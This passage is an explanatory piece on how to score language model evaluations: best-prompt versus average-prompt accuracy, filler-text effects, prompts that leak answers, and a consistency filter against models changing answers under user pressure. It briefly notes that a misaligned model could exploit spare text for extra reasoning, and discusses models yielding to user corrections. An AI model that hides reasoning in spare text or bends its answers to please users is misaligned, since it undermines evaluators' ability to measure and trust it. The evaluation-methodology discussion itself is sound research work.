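Researchers already take such precautions. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer to probe and the cutoff without using the types of problem on which they later measured accuracy. For his arithmetic tests, Greenblatt tried many amounts of filler and repetition on a few Anthropic models, then applied the settings that looked best to a wider group of models. His charts comparing models on two-hop questions do show the best of three settings for each model, but with so few settings the bias is probably small.

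### Whether the best prompt is a fair one

A best-prompt score may overstate how accurate a model is in ordinary use, because people don't normally add filler, such as a count to 300, after a question. If a model gets 46% of questions right without filler and 60% with it, the 60% is misleading for anyone who wants to know how often to trust the model's answers. One reader of Greenblatt's study at first took the 60% for a score without filler. Greenblatt replied that the 60% was more representative for judging the risk from a misaligned model, because such a model will usually have spare text somewhere that it can use in the same way.

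Whether to use a model's score under the best prompt or its average over ordinary prompts depends on what the score is for. An evaluator who needs to rule out a dangerous ability should use the best prompt they can find, since a low score under an ordinary prompt can't rule it out. A harmful hint barely matters for this purpose. It could matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for customers, who should use the average over prompts that customers would write, including those that contain hints.

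The best prompt can also supply the knowledge it is supposed to test. If "The answer is radon" were an allowed prompt, almost any model could answer correctly. The prompt "Tesla died at 86" can therefore help to show that a model knows element 86, but not that it knows Tesla's age at death, because the prompt states it. Adjusting a single cutoff, as Villuri and colleagues did, is safer because one number can't contain the answers to 1,200 questions.

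A developer also can't make a model's ordinary behaviour match its best score by having it ignore what users tell it. Dutta and colleagues tried something like this with two small models. Whenever a model changed its answer, they asked the question twice more without the earlier conversation, and kept the answer only if both replies agreed. This removed the 2 false answers out of 200 that had persisted. But in a separate test where the user's correction was right, the number of correct answers fell from 163 out of 200 to zero.
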